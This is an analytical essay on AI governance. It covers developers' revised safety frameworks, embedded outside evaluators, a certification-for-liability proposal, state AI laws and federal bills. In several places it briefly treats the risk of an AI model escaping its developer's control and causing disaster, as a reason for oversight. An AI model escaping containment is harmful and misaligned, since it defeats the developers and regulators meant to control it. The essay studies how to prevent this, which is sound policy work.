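OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

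Relaxing safeguards because a rival lacks them makes some sense for deliberate misuse. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to design a weapon, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model won't do much to stop them. But the reasoning fails for loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1 per cent chance of escaping and causing a disaster, releasing both raises the chance to 1.99 per cent, so the second release adds almost as much risk as the first.

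Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a unilateral commitment from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The original policy, from 2023, required it to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. According to *Time*, Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant. It also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

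Anthropic argued that stopping alone would not help while less careful rivals continued. The race model supports this when several rivals are close behind. But the original promise was most valuable in that situation, because a company with a comfortable lead can pause without falling behind, even if it has made no promise. The new condition could also fail to apply when it is needed. If three developers are almost level and all adopt it, each can reasonably doubt that it is the leader, and none has to stop.

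Anthropic delayed its next training run in November 2026, though it had no obvious obligation to. A company can therefore act cautiously without a binding promise, but it can also abandon a promise that has become too costly. Rivals deciding whether to slow down too could more easily rely on a commitment that Anthropic couldn't revise on its own.

### Letting outsiders in

The strongest evidence that voluntary arrangements in AI are improving is the access that two leading developers gave outside assessors in late 2026. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, now had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited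 rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

These arrangements address the main weakness of published frameworks, which is that outsiders have to take the company's word for what happens inside. An assessor who can read internal messages and watch training is much harder to mislead than one who only tests a finished model. The staff numbers are still small. INPO had about 360 people in 2007 and borrowed more than 600 others for short assignments in 2006.

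The limits on publication matter more than they would in the nuclear industry. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it can go to a company's board, affect the company's insurance or alert the NRC. An AI assessor that finds a serious problem can do none of these things, so publicity is its main means of pressure. A short redaction to hide a security flaw does little harm, but delaying a report until after a model's release could make it useless for preventing that release. Either company could also end the arrangement, which gives an assessor that wants to stay some reason to be tactful.

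Bank examiners are a less reassuring comparison than Anthropic may have intended, because access does little good if the people who have it don't act. Taylor and Wolak point out that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had the power to object when Citigroup built up hidden risks in 2006, but did not.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Developers would have more reason to accept strict outside checks if they got something in return. Ball, the policy analyst who doubted that developers have much incentive to prevent a $5 trillion disaster, proposed such an exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An online essay, *Liability for Misuse of Models*, describes the proposal in detail.

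Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards for AI developers. A developer could choose to be certified by one of these bodies, which would audit it every year. In exchange, nobody could sue the developer for harm that a customer caused by misusing its model. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour. It also would not cover crimes committed by a model that escaped from the developer's own computers, since no customer would be involved. Ball also allows for removing the protection above some level of harm, and mentions $500 million of property damage as a possible threshold.

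Ball expects several competing bodies to keep up with the technology better than a government agency could. His model is the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, where each company must hire a private adviser to vouch that it meets the rules. Senate Bill 3444 offered developers in Illinois a similar bargain, but without a minimum standard.

Certifiers may compete for customers by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A developer choosing between two certifiers would have a similar reason to prefer the more lenient one.

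*Liability for Misuse of Models* argues that the threat of losing a licence is too weak to stop certifiers from being lenient with clients, and proposes making certifiers put up money that they could lose. For rare disasters, the sum would have to be enormous. Suppose a certifier can keep a client worth $20 million a year by overlooking a weakness, and each year the weakness has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that exposes the certifier's leniency. If the certifier would then lose a business worth $500 million, its expected loss is only $500,000 a year. To make leniency unprofitable, it would also have to put up about $19.5 billion.

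Frequent inspection works better. If government auditors had a 10 per cent chance each year of noticing the leniency and cancelling the licence, the expected loss would be $50 million, and the certifier would do better to be strict. The commission would then need enough experts to check the certifiers' work, which reduces the advantage of leaving certification to the private sector.

The commission might also hesitate to cancel a certifier's licence, because under Ball's plan this removes the protection of every developer the certifier covers. If one certifier covered four of the five leading companies, officials would be under great pressure to issue a warning instead.

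*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes requiring every developer to hire a private regulator. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Tomei and colleagues treat the idea as a framework in which insurers, auditors and other market forces could operate.

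Because developers could not opt out, private regulators could be stricter without driving them out of the scheme. But outcome targets work much better for common accidents than for rare ones. If the target is no more than one catastrophe in 1,000 years, even a careless regulator will probably meet it for decades. The government would therefore have to judge regulators by near misses or by how thoroughly they inspect, and it would again need its own experts.

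### What three states now require

California, New York and Illinois have given some legal force to developers' voluntary frameworks. Each state requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models that take massive computing power to train. Dougherty (2026), in *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, so their rules could work as a national standard.

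| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million per violation |

Illinois also requires outside audits. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

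California can fine a developer for failing to follow its own published framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the developer still writes the framework, and the law sets no minimum level of safety. A company that could be fined for breaking a precise commitment has a reason to replace it with a vague one.

The fines are also small for a leading developer. Schwarcz and Wolff note that California caps them at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If a company with Anthropic's revenue had to delay a release by a week to follow its own framework, the delay would cost it about 850 times as much as the maximum fine for breaking the framework.

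The laws may have more effect through the information they produce. A victim's lawyer could use a broken commitment as evidence of negligence, and damages could be far larger than the fine. Schwarcz and Wolff think California was right to focus on reporting, because insurers and governments need incident records to tell which safeguards work. They regret that companies did not have to report most cyberattacks 20 years ago.

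### Three bills in Congress

No federal law yet regulates frontier AI in this way, but members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

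Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast models' capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

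The power to block a model works even when the developer has little money, unlike fines and lawsuits. Requiring approval before release would still miss the danger that a model can escape or be stolen while its developer is testing it. Evaluators inside the company might notice that danger earlier.

### How public rules fail

Rules can arrive too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow more than twentyfold in that time. Congress also tends to leave the details to agencies. Taylor and Wolak report that the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis, called for 235 separate sets of rules, and the industry lobbied over them.

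Expertise is also scarce. In 2012 the NRC had about 4,000 staff and a $1 billion budget to regulate a technology that had changed little in decades. An AI regulator would have to recruit from the same small group of researchers as the companies it supervised, which could pay far more. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that regulators face many of the problems that defeated cyber insurers, including uncertainty about which safeguards to require.

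An agency can also come to serve the industry it regulates, which economists call capture. Taylor and Wolak's main example is Fannie Mae, the government-backed mortgage company whose risky guarantees contributed to the 2008 crisis. It found jobs for politicians' friends and relatives, paid famous economists to write that it posed little risk, and persuaded officials to have critical reports rewritten. According to a congressional study, the government's favourable treatment was worth $2 billion to the company. Ball fears that a single AI regulator would attract lobbying from many other groups, such as professions that want the law to require a licensed human to check an AI system's work.

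Regulators can be too strict as well as too lax. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) found a system that punishes failure but can't reward success, so officials avoid risk and put correct procedure ahead of good results. An AI regulator with the same incentives might block a model that would have saved many lives, since nobody could identify the patients it would have helped.

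These are strong arguments about how to design a regulator, but weaker arguments against having one. Capture is a smaller danger when decisions are public and open to challenge. The NRC must base its licensing decisions on evidence from public hearings, and its commissioners may not discuss a pending case privately with the companies involved. Letting a regulator use its power to block only against a few catastrophic risks would also reduce the harm from excessive caution.

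A regulator can fill some gaps in its expertise by using an industry body's work. The NRC relies on INPO to accredit the training of plant staff, and some commentators think the NRC leaves too much to INPO. But the NRC has its own inspectors and can close a reactor whatever INPO concludes. None of the three state AI laws gives officials the power to stop the release of a dangerous model.
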